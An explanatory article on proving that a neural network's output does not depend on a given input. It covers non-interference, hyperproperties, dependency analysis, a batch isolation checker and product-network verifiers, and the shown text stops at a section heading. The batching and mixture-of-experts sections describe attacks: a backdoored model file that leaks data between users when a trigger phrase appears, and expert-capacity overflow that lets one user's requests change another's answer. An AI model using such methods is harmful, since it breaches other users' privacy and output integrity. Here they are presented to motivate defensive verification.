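# Proving that a neural network's output does not depend on a given input

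## What does it mean for a network's output not to depend on an input?

A neural network computes output numbers from input numbers, using arithmetic whose details come from training on data rather than from a programmer. People who deploy a network sometimes need to know that a particular input has no influence on the output. A lender may have to show that an applicant's gender plays no part in a loan decision. A hospital that shares a model's predictions may want to be sure that they are not affected by one private field in the patient's record. Such a requirement is a statement about the function the network computes, so one can try to prove it mathematically. This is a problem in neural network verification, an offshoot of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs.

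The phrase "does not depend on" can be defined in several ways, and a proof needs one exact definition. A network can satisfy one definition but not another.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the theory concerns feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its results to the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights *W*, a vector of biases *b* and an activation function *f*. A layer that receives the vector *v* computes *f*(*Wv* + *b*). In a ReLU network, *f* is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units.

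Training sets a neural network's weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The activations are the values that the units take while the network processes an input, and the network computes them again for each input. A run is one input together with the activations and output it produces. In *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, Urban (2024) writes out a small ReLU network as a program of about a dozen lines, in which the weights are literal constants, the activations are variables, and each ReLU is an instruction to replace a variable with zero if it is negative. A proof about a trained network treats the weights as known and the inputs, and therefore the activations, as unknown.

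Here is a network with two inputs, *x* and *s*, four hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x + s),  h₂ = ReLU(−x − s),  h₃ = ReLU(s),  h₄ = ReLU(−s)

y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄

All biases are zero, and the output unit uses the identity activation. Suppose the output may depend on *x* but must not depend on *s*. Then we call *x* an allowed input and *s* an excluded input.

On the face of it the requirement fails, because *s* feeds every one of the four hidden units with a weight of 1 or −1. But for any number *z*, ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*: if *z* is positive or zero, the first term is *z* and the second is zero, and if *z* is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −*z*, so that subtracting it gives *z* again. Hence h₁ − h₂ = *x* + *s* and h₃ − h₄ = *s*, and the output is (*x* + *s*) − *s* = *x*. A few runs show the cancellation at work:

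| x | s | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The activations change with *s*, but the output does not. This network is contrived, but the trick is common in hand-built examples. Bollig uses the same identity in a network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

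### Non-interference

Write an input as a pair (*u*, *v*), where *u* holds all the allowed inputs and *v* all the excluded ones. A network *N* has non-interference when

for all u, v and v′:  N(u, v) = N(u, v′).

A network *N*'s output does not depend on the excluded part of its input if any two inputs that agree on the allowed part give the same output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states an equivalent condition, calling the allowed part "public" and the excluded part "secret": for all inputs *x* and *x*′, if *x* and *x*′ agree on the public coordinates, then *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*′). The condition holds trivially if every coordinate is allowed, since the two inputs are then identical, and it requires *N* to be constant if no coordinate is allowed.

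People now apply this idea to neural networks, but Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for computers shared by several users, only some of whom were cleared to handle secrets. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, presents the definition as a test in which one group's commands are deleted from a sequence and the remaining commands are run. For any sequence, the other group must observe exactly what it would have observed without the deletion.

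An input can't be deleted from a neural network, because every input slot always holds some number, so the definition that applies to networks compares two runs instead. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) requires that if two input sequences are the same once the sensitive inputs are removed, then the outputs visible to untrusted users are the same too. For a deterministic system, this is equivalent to the definition that deletes inputs. If every run has the same visible outputs as its stripped-down version, then two runs with the same stripped-down version have the same visible outputs as each other. Conversely, a run and its stripped-down version differ only in the sensitive inputs, so the two-run definition requires their visible outputs to match. By the same reasoning, one can replace the sensitive input with any fixed reference value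 instead of deleting it. With 0 as the reference value, the output of the network above is independent of *s* exactly when *N*(*x*, *s*) = *N*(*x*, 0) for all *x* and *s*.

The formula does not mention secrecy. Tschantz and colleagues point out that analysts also use it to make sure that untrusted data cannot affect an output that others will trust.

Not depending on an input is a severe condition. Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, considers a program that compares a user's guess with a stored password and reports whether they match. The guess is the allowed input and the password is the excluded one. If the guess is "abc", the program returns "true" for one password and "false" for all others, so it lacks non-interference, even though a failed guess reveals almost nothing about a decent password. Trained networks also tend to fail the condition, though usually by a margin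 far too small to matter, as Wurm remarks.

### Why one run refutes nothing

Verification mostly deals with simpler requirements. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines a property of a network as a set of inputs and a set of outputs. The network satisfies the property if every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For example, a rule for a collision-avoidance network might require it to advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. If the network advises something else on even one such input, that input is a counterexample to the rule, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

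A single run cannot show that a network violates non-interference. Suppose that a network computes *x* + *s*, and that an observer sees it turn the input (2, 3) into 5. A network that outputs 5 for every input would have produced the same run, and that network has non-interference. The same argument applies to any single run of any network. A counterexample needs two runs that agree on *x* but have different outputs, such as (2, 3) with output 5 and (2, 4) with output 6. Even a million runs would not disprove non-interference if each had a different value of *x*, because some function of *x* alone would fit them all.

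In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider built the general theory of such requirements. They call the record of one execution a trace. A trace property classifies each trace on its own as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas a hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Non-interference is their opening example of a hyperproperty that is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which others exist. They single out *k*-safety hyperproperties, whose violations can always be demonstrated with at most *k* finite traces. Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken had already introduced the term 2-safety for the case *k* = 2, informally describing it as a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces". A plainer name for a 2-safety property is a two-run property.

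This has practical consequences. Most tools check one run at a time, and the usual remedy is to join two copies of the network into a product network that shares the allowed inputs. Proof by cases also needs care. When a one-run property holds on each of two sets of inputs, it holds on both sets together. Consider, however, the network

y = x + ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

The output is *x* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and *x* + 1 when *s* is between 2 and 3. It does not depend on *s* within either range, but it does across the two ranges together, because moving *s* from one range to the other changes the output even if *x* stays the same. If we instead split the range of *x* and the output does not depend on *s* in any part, then it does not depend on *s* over the whole range, because two inputs with the same *x* always fall in the same part.

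### What a proof adds to testing

An engineer could test for independence by running the network on many pairs of inputs that differ only in the excluded part. Every pair that disagrees settles the matter. Pairs that agree settle very little, and it takes only three extra hidden units to see why. Add to the running example

h₅ = ReLU(s − c),  h₆ = ReLU(s − c − d),  h₇ = ReLU(s − c − 2d)

and add (h₅ − 2h₆ + h₇)/*d* to the output. The new term is zero when *s* lies below *c* or above *c* + 2*d*. In between it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. Let *c* be 0.5 and *d* be one hundred-millionth. A tester who draws *s* at random between 0 and 1, a million and a half times, has about a 97 per cent chance of never landing on the spike, and will report a network whose output is *x*.

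The figure of 1.5 million comes from the number of simulated encounters in the earlier certification of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version of the system is implemented as 45 ReLU networks with 300 hidden units each. Urban quotes researchers who later set out to verify these networks and judged that even this much testing cannot prove the absence of faulty behaviour, because the inputs vary continuously.

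Tschantz and colleagues proved a similar general result for an analyst who can feed inputs to a system and watch its outputs but can neither look inside nor reset it, roughly like someone investigating an advertising platform from outside. Apart from trivial cases, any method that ever declares non-interference on this kind of evidence will declare it falsely for some system, because a different system could produce the same outputs for the tested inputs and still violate non-interference on others. Using the system's internals avoids this problem, and a trained network's internals are completely known when its weights are available.

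A verifier is a program that takes a network and a stated property and tries either to prove the property for a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, or to find a counterexample. For independence, a counterexample is a pair of inputs. A method is sound if it never proves something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Boetius and Leue ask for both. Many fast methods are sound but not complete, so they sometimes end without an answer.

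Urban illustrates the difference between soundness and completeness with a bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, which adds up to €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro before adding gives €16. The rounded total is never less than the true one, so any upper limit it proves is correct, and the method is sound. But it is incomplete, because it cannot show that the total is below €15, which is true. Rounding up more finely, to €2.50, €3, €4 and €5.50, lowers the estimate to €15 but makes the sums slightly harder. Verifiers for neural networks face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. For ReLU networks, a method that is both sound and complete exists in principle, though it may take a long time to run. Bollig shows this by translating networks and specifications into a logic of linear arithmetic that a computer can decide.

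### Weaker requirements and smaller ranges

Non-interference as defined above, or exact independence, requires the outputs to be equal digit for digit. Two weaker requirements allow some difference between the outputs.

Decision independence requires *N*(*u*, *v*) and *N*(*u*, *v*′) to lead to the same choice of class, but the outputs themselves may differ. A classifier typically has one output, or score, per class and picks the class with the highest score. If it has only one output, it may instead check whether the score exceeds a threshold. Wurm breaks ties in favor of the class listed first. Bollig requires the set of all top-scoring classes to stay the same, which is slightly stricter, since the scores (1, 1) and (1, 0) lead to the same choice under Wurm's rule but have different sets of top-scoring classes.

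Tolerance independence puts a limit ε on the movement of the scores:

|Nⱼ(u, v) − Nⱼ(u, v′)| ≤ ε  for every output j.

Exact independence is the case ε = 0, and it implies both of the weaker requirements. Neither of those implies the other. To see this, change one weight of the running example, so that h₃ enters the output with a weight of −1.001 instead of −1. The network now computes

y = x − 0.001 · ReLU(s).

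Let *s* range from −1 to 1. Exact independence fails, because for *x* = 2 the output is 2 when *s* = 0 and 1.999 when *s* = 1. Tolerance independence holds with ε = 0.001. Now suppose the decision is yes when *y* exceeds 0.5 and no otherwise. For *x* = 0.5005, the decision is yes when *s* = 0 and no when *s* = 1, so decision independence fails even though the output changes by only 0.001. Decision independence can also hold when tolerance independence fails. If a network's two scores change from (10, 0) to (1000, 0), the decision stays the same but the change exceeds any reasonable tolerance. The two requirements are connected only through the margin, which is the winning score's lead over the next highest score. If no score moves by more than ε and the margin is greater than 2ε, the decision cannot change, because the winning score falls by at most ε and any other score rises by at most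 ε.

One can also weaken the claim by restricting it from all inputs to a region *R*, for instance all ages from 18 to 100 and all incomes up to some ceiling. Bollig states decision independence in this form, requiring that any two inputs in *R* that agree on the allowed coordinates lead to the same decision. A claim that holds for one set of inputs also holds for every subset of it. This is an instance of Clarkson and Schneider's theorem that removing runs from a system never breaks a *k*-safety property.

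The region matters more for some variants than for others. Over the whole number line, the altered network fails every tolerance, because *s* can grow without limit and the output changes with it. The shape of the region also matters. If *R* contains only points with *s* = *x*, no two different points in *R* have the same *x*, so there is nothing to compare, and even a network that outputs *s* passes. A region that lets each input vary over its own range, independently of the others, avoids this problem.

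The weakest claims concern a single known input (u₀, v₀) and require that the output not change when the excluded part moves away from v₀ while the allowed part stays at u₀. For *x* = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, the altered network passes easily in its decision form, for every *s* from −1 to 1. One run is enough to refute such a claim, because the output at the known input can be computed in advance and compared with the output of any other run. Boetius and Leue make this observation about robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given input do not change its classification. They also note the drawback that guarantees around known inputs leave most of the input space uncovered.

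Independence is easily confused with robustness. Robustness requires the decision to stay the same when any of the inputs change slightly, whereas independence requires it to stay the same when only the excluded inputs change, by as much as the region allows. Boetius and Leue point out that if any two nearby points must always receive the same class, the network can only ever give one class, because a chain of small steps connects any two points. A network that satisfies decision independence everywhere can still give different classes to points whose allowed inputs differ, because no chain of changes to the excluded inputs alone connects those points.

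### Functional and statistical independence

All of these variants are statements about a function. Statistics instead defines independence for random quantities. Two of them are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Phan measures departures from independence by mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. Mutual information is zero exactly when the output and the secret are statistically independent. Computing it requires both the network and the distribution of its inputs.

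In the running example, the output is always *x*. Suppose that both inputs are 0 or 1, that each value is equally common, and that *x* and *s* agree in nine cases out of ten. An observer who sees the output can then guess *s* correctly nine times out of ten, and the mutual information between *s* and the output is about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. The network still has non-interference, because changing *s* while *x* stays fixed does not change the output.

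The reverse also occurs. The network

y = ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(s − x)

computes the distance between its inputs, which for zeros and ones is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If *x* is a fair coin flip unrelated to *s*, then the output is 1 half the time whatever *s* is, and seeing it reveals nothing about *s*. Yet for every fixed *x*, changing *s* changes the output. Let the coin now come up 1 in nine cases out of ten, and the statistical independence disappears as well: the output is 1 with probability 0.9 when *s* = 0 and with probability 0.1 when *s* = 1. Not a single weight has changed.

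Functional independence implies statistical independence when the allowed and excluded inputs are statistically independent of each other. Non-interference makes the output a function of the allowed inputs alone, so under this condition the output is also statistically independent of the excluded inputs. Phan treats non-interference as zero leakage, which is correct when the condition holds, but data about people rarely meet it. A loan model can have exact functional independence from gender and still approve men and women at different rates if its allowed inputs include income or occupation.

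Non-interference does rule out a causal effect. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system has interference exactly when the sensitive inputs can have an effect on the visible outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. They used Judea Pearl's definition, under which a variable has an effect if setting it to different values by intervention can change the distribution of the outcome. Anyone with a copy of a network can run this experiment by overwriting *s* and leaving *x* alone. The result does not depend on how often *x* and *s* occur together in the population, so a proof of non-interference over all inputs remains valid when the population changes.

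## Can independence be read off a network's wiring?

The simplest proofs of non-interference need almost no arithmetic. If a lender's model has no input slot for gender, changing an applicant's recorded gender cannot change the output, because the network never receives it. The same is true if the slot exists but every weight on the connections leaving it is exactly zero, because the first layer multiplies the value by zero. Both proofs hold whatever the other weights are, so an engineer could retrain the network without invalidating them, as long as the slot stays absent or its weights stay at zero. A weight of even 0.000001 would invalidate the proof, because a large enough change in the input could still affect the output.

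Dependency analysis extends this reasoning to the whole network. It treats the network as a graph of operations and checks whether any path leads from an excluded input *s* to an output. If none does, the output is independent of *s* for every setting of the weights. This is because a unit that no path from *s* reaches computes its value only from other units that no path from *s* reaches. It follows, layer by layer, that none of these values can change when *s* does.

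### Counting the paths

Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, designed a type of network around this principle. They wanted a network to estimate the probability of each component of a data point from the components before it, so output *d* could depend only on inputs 1 to *d* − 1. To guarantee this, they multiplied each weight matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of zeros and ones, with a zero for each connection to be removed.

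The numbering of the hidden units determines the masks. In a network with *D* inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit gets a number *m* between 1 and *D* − 1 and keeps only its connections from inputs 1 to *m*. Output *d* keeps only its connections from hidden units whose number is below *d*. A path from input *j* to output *d* through a hidden unit numbered *m* therefore needs *j* ≤ *m* < *d*, so *j* must be less than *d*.

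One can check the result by multiplying the two mask matrices together. Each entry of the product is the number of paths between one input and one output. With three inputs and two hidden units numbered 1 and 2, the product is:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every zero in this table is a proof of exact independence. Output 1 has no paths at all and is a constant. For a deeper network one multiplies the masks of all the layers, and the same argument goes through. Training never touches the masks, so the zeros survive whatever values the remaining weights take. (Attention masks, which hide later words from earlier ones in language models, serve a similar purpose.)

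### False alarms

The running example has two paths from *x* to the output, through h₁ and h₂, and four from *s*, one through each hidden unit. Because of the paths from *s*, dependency analysis cannot prove that the output is independent of *s*, although the output is always *x*. The method is sound, since an input with no path to the output cannot affect it, but incomplete, since a particular trained network's output may be independent of an input even when a path connects them.

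The same function can even get a different verdict if someone writes it differently. The network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

also outputs *x* for every input, and in it *s* has no connections at all. Dependency analysis proves independence for this network and fails for the running example, though no run could tell the two apart.

Multiplying the signed weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products is not a sound test of independence in a ReLU network. If all the activation functions were the identity, this total would be the input's coefficient in the output, and zero would prove independence. In the running example, the paths from *s* through h₁ and h₂ contribute 1 each, and the paths through h₃ and h₄ contribute −1 each, so the total is zero. The total is also zero in the earlier distance network, ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(s − x), where the two paths from *s* contribute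 −1 and 1, yet the output depends on *s*. To prove independence in the running example without also wrongly reporting it in the distance network, a method has to take into account which ReLUs are switched on for which inputs. Wurm turns the exact question into whether two rewired copies of the network compute the same function.

In a ReLU network whose weights can take any values, the output is independent of *s* for all weights exactly when no path leads from *s* to the output. If a path does exist, we can set every weight on it to 1 and every other weight and bias to 0. Any positive *s* then reaches the output unchanged, so the wiring allows a network that depends on *s*. Dependency analysis therefore works best where designers meant to keep two things apart by construction, and helps little where training has happened to make an influence cancel out.

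### Keeping users apart in a batch

A design should keep different users' requests apart, for example. A server running a neural network usually processes several requests as a batch in a single pass to make better use of the hardware. For each user, the allowed input is that user's own request, and the excluded inputs are the other requests in the batch.

Many networks seem to have non-interference between users automatically. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes models without mixture-of-experts layers (discussed below) as processing the inputs in a batch entirely in parallel, so that one input cannot affect another. But servers often run model files that strangers have uploaded to public websites, and someone could tamper with such a file so that it passes data between users. The change might be a few operations among thousands and stay dormant until a secret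 phrase appears in a request, so ordinary tests would be very unlikely to find it.

Küchler, Petrov, Grobler and Shumailov built the Batch Isolation Checker in 2025 to rule this out by proof. It adapts an old technique from computer security. In the original version, as *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) recounts, a programmer labels some information as confidential, and the compiler verifies that none of it flows into non-confidential channels. Information can flow directly, as when a program sets *y* = *s* + 1, or through a decision, as when it sets *y* to 1 if *s* is positive and to 0 otherwise. The branching in ordinary software is often so intricate that an analysis can only point to potential leaks, but a trained network is mostly a fixed list of operations on arrays of numbers, which makes a proof feasible.

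The checker reads networks in ONNX, a standard file format that describes a model as a graph of such operations. For every array, or tensor, the checker creates a shadow tensor of the same shape that holds labels instead of numbers. Each label records whose data might have influenced the number in that position. The checker labels the inputs by user, works out the labels for each operation in turn, and compares the labels at the output with the expected ones. The proof is complete if each user's part of the output carries only that user's label.

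The checker labels each value with two numbers, the smallest and largest user numbers among the users involved. It doesn't store the full set of users because a large batch has a vast number of possible sets. User 3's data start with the label (3, 3). When an operation combines two values, the new label takes the smaller of the two minimums and the larger of the two maximums, so (3, 3) and (5, 5) give (3, 5). If the numbers in a label are equal, exactly one user is involved, and otherwise at least two are. The label (3, 5) doesn't show whether user 4 is also involved, but this doesn't matter because the proof has already failed. Unequal numbers can't become equal again, because further combinations can never raise the first number or lower the second.

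Weights and other constants belong to no user, so their label is (+∞, −∞). Combining it with another label leaves that label unchanged. For example, the minimum of 3 and +∞ is 3, and so is the maximum of 3 and −∞. A separate flag marks numbers that the network draws at random. Later operations must account for any value such a number could take, whereas they can use a constant's fixed value directly.

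Each type of operation needs a rule for its labels, usually a much simpler one than the operation itself:

- An operation on single numbers, such as ReLU, copies the label.
- Adding two tensors position by position combines the two labels at each position.
- Each entry of a matrix product combines the labels of the row and the column that go into it. Convolutions and maximums similarly combine the labels of all the numbers they draw on.
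- An operation that only rearranges numbers, such as reshaping a table into a list, rearranges the labels in the same way.

Operations that fetch or overwrite entries at given positions need their own rules. If the position is a constant in the file, the file shows which entry moves where. If the network computes the position from someone's request, a sound rule has to assume that the result may depend on that request and on every entry the operation might have fetched.

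In the running example with a batch of two users, user 1 sends *x* = 2 and *s* = 3, and user 2 sends *x* = −1 and *s* = 3. Each user's numbers occupy one row of the tensor.

| Step | User 1's row | Labels | User 2's row | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | 2, 3 | all (1, 1) | −1, 3 | all (2, 2) |
| multiply by first-layer weights | 5, −5, 3, −3 | all (1, 1) | 2, −2, 3, −3 | all (2, 2) |
| ReLU | 5, 0, 3, 0 | all (1, 1) | 2, 0, 3, 0 | all (2, 2) |
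| multiply by output weights | 2 | (1, 1) | −1 | (2, 2) |

The numbers are only illustrative, since the labels are the same for any requests and any weights. Each entry of a matrix product combines one user's row with a column of weights, and the weights are neutral, so the rows never mix. The network therefore isolates the two users from each other, even though dependency analysis could not show that the output is independent of *s* within a single request.

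The same false alarm occurs if *x* comes from user 1 and *s* from user 2. Then h₁ and h₂ carry the label (1, 2), and so does the output, so the checker would flag the network even though the output is still just *x*.

### What the checker found in public models

The developers tried the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They took the 519 of its 546 repositories that had permissive licences. Many repositories contained the same model in several numerical formats, and the developers kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. This left 1,680 distinct model files, totalling about a terabyte.

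| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| proved isolated | 361 | 21% |
| leak between users | 269 | 16% |
| no verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

The last row is large because a file had to meet several conditions before it could get a verdict. It had to pass a validity check, and the size of every tensor had to be known in advance. The model had to use batching, and the developers had to work out which dimension of its inputs and outputs separated one user from the next, which they did partly from the names of the inputs and partly by hand. The checker also needed a label rule for every operation in the file. Files that failed any of these conditions were not analysed, so they may or may not leak. Some of the conditions should be easier to meet for a company checking its own model, since its engineers know how the inputs are laid out.

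The analysis was fast enough to be practical. Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and no GPU, and each model version needs only one analysis, which can be done before anyone uses the model.

The developers traced the leaks to dynamic quantisation, a common way of making networks more efficient, rather than to sabotage. It replaces the numbers in a tensor with whole numbers from 0 to 255, which take up less memory. The operation spaces these 256 levels evenly between the smallest and largest values in the tensor. Because the tensor holds the whole batch, an extreme value from one user changes the spacing for every user in the batch.

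Suppose the running example quantises its hidden layer in this way. With the two requests in the worked example, the hidden values range from 0 to 5, so the levels are 5/255 apart. User 1's values 5 and 3 fall exactly on levels 255 and 153, and user 1's output is the correct 2. If user 2 instead sends *x* = 50 and *s* = 50, the largest hidden value becomes 100 and the levels are about 0.39 apart. User 1's 5 then rounds to level 13, which stands for 5.10, and the 3 rounds to level 8, which stands for 3.14. User 1's output changes to about 1.96, so the two runs are a counterexample to non-interference.

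With dynamic quantisation the dependence is real, although a flag from the checker does not always mean a leak, as the false alarm above shows. The developers acknowledge that the leak may be hard to exploit. It may also be small enough to preserve tolerance independence for some useful ε, but the checker cannot establish this, because its labels record which users influenced a number but not by how much. Finding the range separately for each user's row would remove the leak. The 16 per cent figure is not an estimate for models in general, because the developers chose 8-bit versions as one of their two formats, and dynamic quantisation occurs in those versions.

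This leak is different from the small numerical differences that can appear when a server changes its batch size. Those differences come from the order in which the hardware adds up a request's own numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that they do not come from the values in other people's requests.

A successful proof has limits too. It holds for one fixed set of input sizes, so a company that serves requests of several lengths has to check the model at each one. The checker cannot handle models in which a tensor's size depends on the data, for example because an operation discards all the zeros in a list. The shadow tensor would then have no fixed shape, and the length of the list would itself carry information. The proof covers the graph in the model file, but not the compiler or the software that serves the model. It also doesn't cover timing. If one user's request delays the whole batch,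 another user may learn something from the delay, even if the output is unchanged.

### Experts with limited room

Mixture-of-experts layers can break isolation by design. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores subnetworks called experts for each token, and normally only the *k* highest-scoring experts process it, which saves computation. Mixtral-8×7B, a widely used open model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion per token.

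Choosing experts in this way need not mix users, because a token's scores depend only on the request it belongs to. The trouble comes from limits on how many tokens an expert will accept, as Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, explain. Engineers set such limits to avoid wasting memory and computation when some experts are more popular than others. For a batch of *B* requests with *T* tokens each, and *n* experts, the limit per expert is

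kCBT / n, rounded to a whole number,

where *C* is an adjustable amount of slack. Take two requests of two tokens each, two experts, *k* = 1 and *C* = 1. Each expert then has room for two tokens. If all four tokens prefer the first expert, the first request fills it up, and the second request's tokens miss out. They may go to another expert, or skip the layer and continue unprocessed. Had the first request preferred the second expert, the second request would have got its first choice. Its output can therefore change although its own text has not.

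The last request in the batch is the most exposed because tokens queue in order. The first request is fully protected only when each token goes to a single expert. With *k* = 2, the router assigns all tokens' first choices before any second choices, so a later request can take a place that would otherwise have gone to an earlier request's second choice.

Hayes and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral. The default version has no such limit and is not affected, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert in a batch of 96. They then found other requests that changed the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. They could cause an error with a limit of a fifth of the batch, but not with a limit of half the batch or more. This failure is only weak evidence of safety, because they searched at random. The queues are certain to keep requests isolated only when each expert has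 room for the whole batch, because then no queue can overflow. Even then, a method that checks only the wiring would find a path from every request through the queue counter to every other request, and would raise a false alarm.

In other designs, tokens compete explicitly for experts. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) introduced a scheme for image models that sorts the tokens from all the images in a batch by their highest routing score and assigns them to experts in that order. In expert-choice routing, the subject of *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, each expert instead picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. This gives every expert the same load, but a token may get no expert at all, depending on the other tokens' scores.

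Recent methods increase this dependence to save time. Even if each token uses few experts, a batch may need nearly all of them. *XShare* (2026) reports 62 per cent for batches of 32 tokens and 95 per cent for batches of 64, and loading so many experts from memory takes up most of the time when a model generates text. Several methods therefore choose experts for the whole batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) first gives each token a few of its preferred experts, whatever else is in the batch, and then lets it also use experts that the batch has loaded for other tokens. The first step alone would keep a token's result independent of other users' requests, but the additional experts make it depend on them. The first step is meant to keep the quality of each response from falling much, but the method sets no limit on how far another user's request can change an output. *BASE* (2026)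 estimates how much the current tokens would lose if the layer dropped an expert, and picks the active experts for each batch accordingly.

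## How can a tool that checks one run compare two?

Dependency analysis cannot prove that the running example ignores *s*, because the proof depends on the weights and on which ReLUs are active. Verifiers take both into account, but most check one run at a time. They can check non-interference by using a product network, in which one run contains two runs of the original network.

### The product network

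Take a network *N* with allowed inputs *u* and excluded inputs *v*. The construction has four steps:

1. Copy *N*, with all its weights and biases.
2. Connect the allowed inputs *u* to both copies.
3. Connect the excluded inputs *v* to the first copy only, and give the second copy its own excluded inputs *v*′, with the same ranges.
4. Subtract the second copy's outputs from the first copy's.

The result is a product network that computes

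D(u, v, v′) = N(u, v) − N(u, v′).

*N* has non-interference exactly when *D* outputs zero for every input, which is a property of single runs of *D*. If *D* outputs anything else for some (*u*, *v*, *v*′), then the runs of *N* on (*u*, *v*) and (*u*, *v*′) refute non-interference. In the running example, the product network has three inputs, *x*, *s* and *s*′, and eight hidden units.

To compare two calls to a program, one can write a second program that makes both calls in sequence and run an ordinary checker on it. This technique comes from software verification, where it is called self-composition. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) illustrates it with a division routine that should be monotonic. Combining calls becomes awkward when the original program is recursive, but a feedforward network has no recursion or loops. Athavale, Bartocci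 and colleagues simply duplicate the network's nodes and connections in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024).

Non-interference can also be stated as the equivalence of two networks. Let *A* and *B* both take the inputs (*u*, *v*, *v*′). *A* computes *N*(*u*, *v*) and has zero weights on *v*′, while *B* computes *N*(*u*, *v*′) and has zero weights on *v*. The two differ only in their first layer, and *N* has non-interference exactly when they give the same output for every input. Methods for checking whether a retrained or compressed network still computes the same function can therefore be used here too.

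Fixing the second copy's excluded inputs at a reference value, as before, often simplifies that copy. With *s*′ = 0, the second copy of the running example becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the tool must then prove that this equals the first copy. Fixing the inputs also works for decision independence. For tolerance independence, showing that every output lies within ε of the reference output guarantees only that any two outputs lie within 2ε of each other.

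Boetius and Leue generalise the product with two auxiliary networks. One turns a point in a box, meaning a separate range for each coordinate, into the inputs that are to be compared. The other takes these inputs and the resulting outputs and computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. Nobody trains these networks. Their designer sets the weights by hand so that they express the requirement exactly. For tolerance independence, the first network would turn (*u*, *v*, *v*′) into the pair (*u*, *v*) and (*u*, *v*′), and the second would compute

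ε − maxⱼ |Nⱼ(u, v) − Nⱼ(u, v′)|.

ReLUs are enough to build the auxiliary networks, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). The auxiliary networks and the copies of *N* together form one large network, and the verifier must prove that this network's output is never negative.

The first auxiliary network matters more when the pairs to be compared do not form a box. Checking monotonicity, for example, requires pairs in which input *i* is at least as large in the second run as in the first. Boetius and Leue's auxiliary network takes any two values of input *i* and passes the smaller to the first copy and the larger to the second. An existing verifier can then check the property if it accepts networks that branch in this way. Boetius and Leue do not expect the method to replace specialised techniques, but it allows a comparison with them and covers properties for which nobody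 has written a specialised verifier.

### Bounds on the running example

Let *x* range from 0 to 1, and *s* and *s*′ from −1 to 1. The simplest form of bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. The sum *x* + *s* lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The other three units, h₂, h₃ and h₄, each lie between 0 and 1. The smallest value these ranges allow for y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄ is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the largest is 2 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 3. The second copy's output has the same range, so the difference *D* lies between −5 and 5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the difference is always zero.

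The ranges are loose because they ignore connections between units. For example, h₃ and h₄ cannot both be 1, since one equals 1 only when *s* = 1 and the other only when *s* = −1. Linear bounds keep some of these connections by relating each unit to its input. When *s* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*s*) never lies above the line (*s* + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph, and never lies below 0 or *s*. A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with such inequalities. A linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, then finds the largest and smallest outputs these inequalities allow.

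For one copy of the running example, this gives an output between −7/6 and 11/6. If we bound the copies separately and subtract, the difference lies between −3 and 3. Putting both copies into one linear program with a common *x* narrows that range to between −7/3 and 7/3.

The worst case in that last program has *x* = 0 and *s* = *s*′ = 0, so the two runs are identical. Every hidden unit should output zero, but the relaxation allows h₁ = 2/3 and h₄ = 1/2 in the first copy, and h₂ = 2/3 and h₃ = 1/2 in the second. The relaxation can therefore introduce different errors in each copy even though the copies share the input.

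### Splitting into cases

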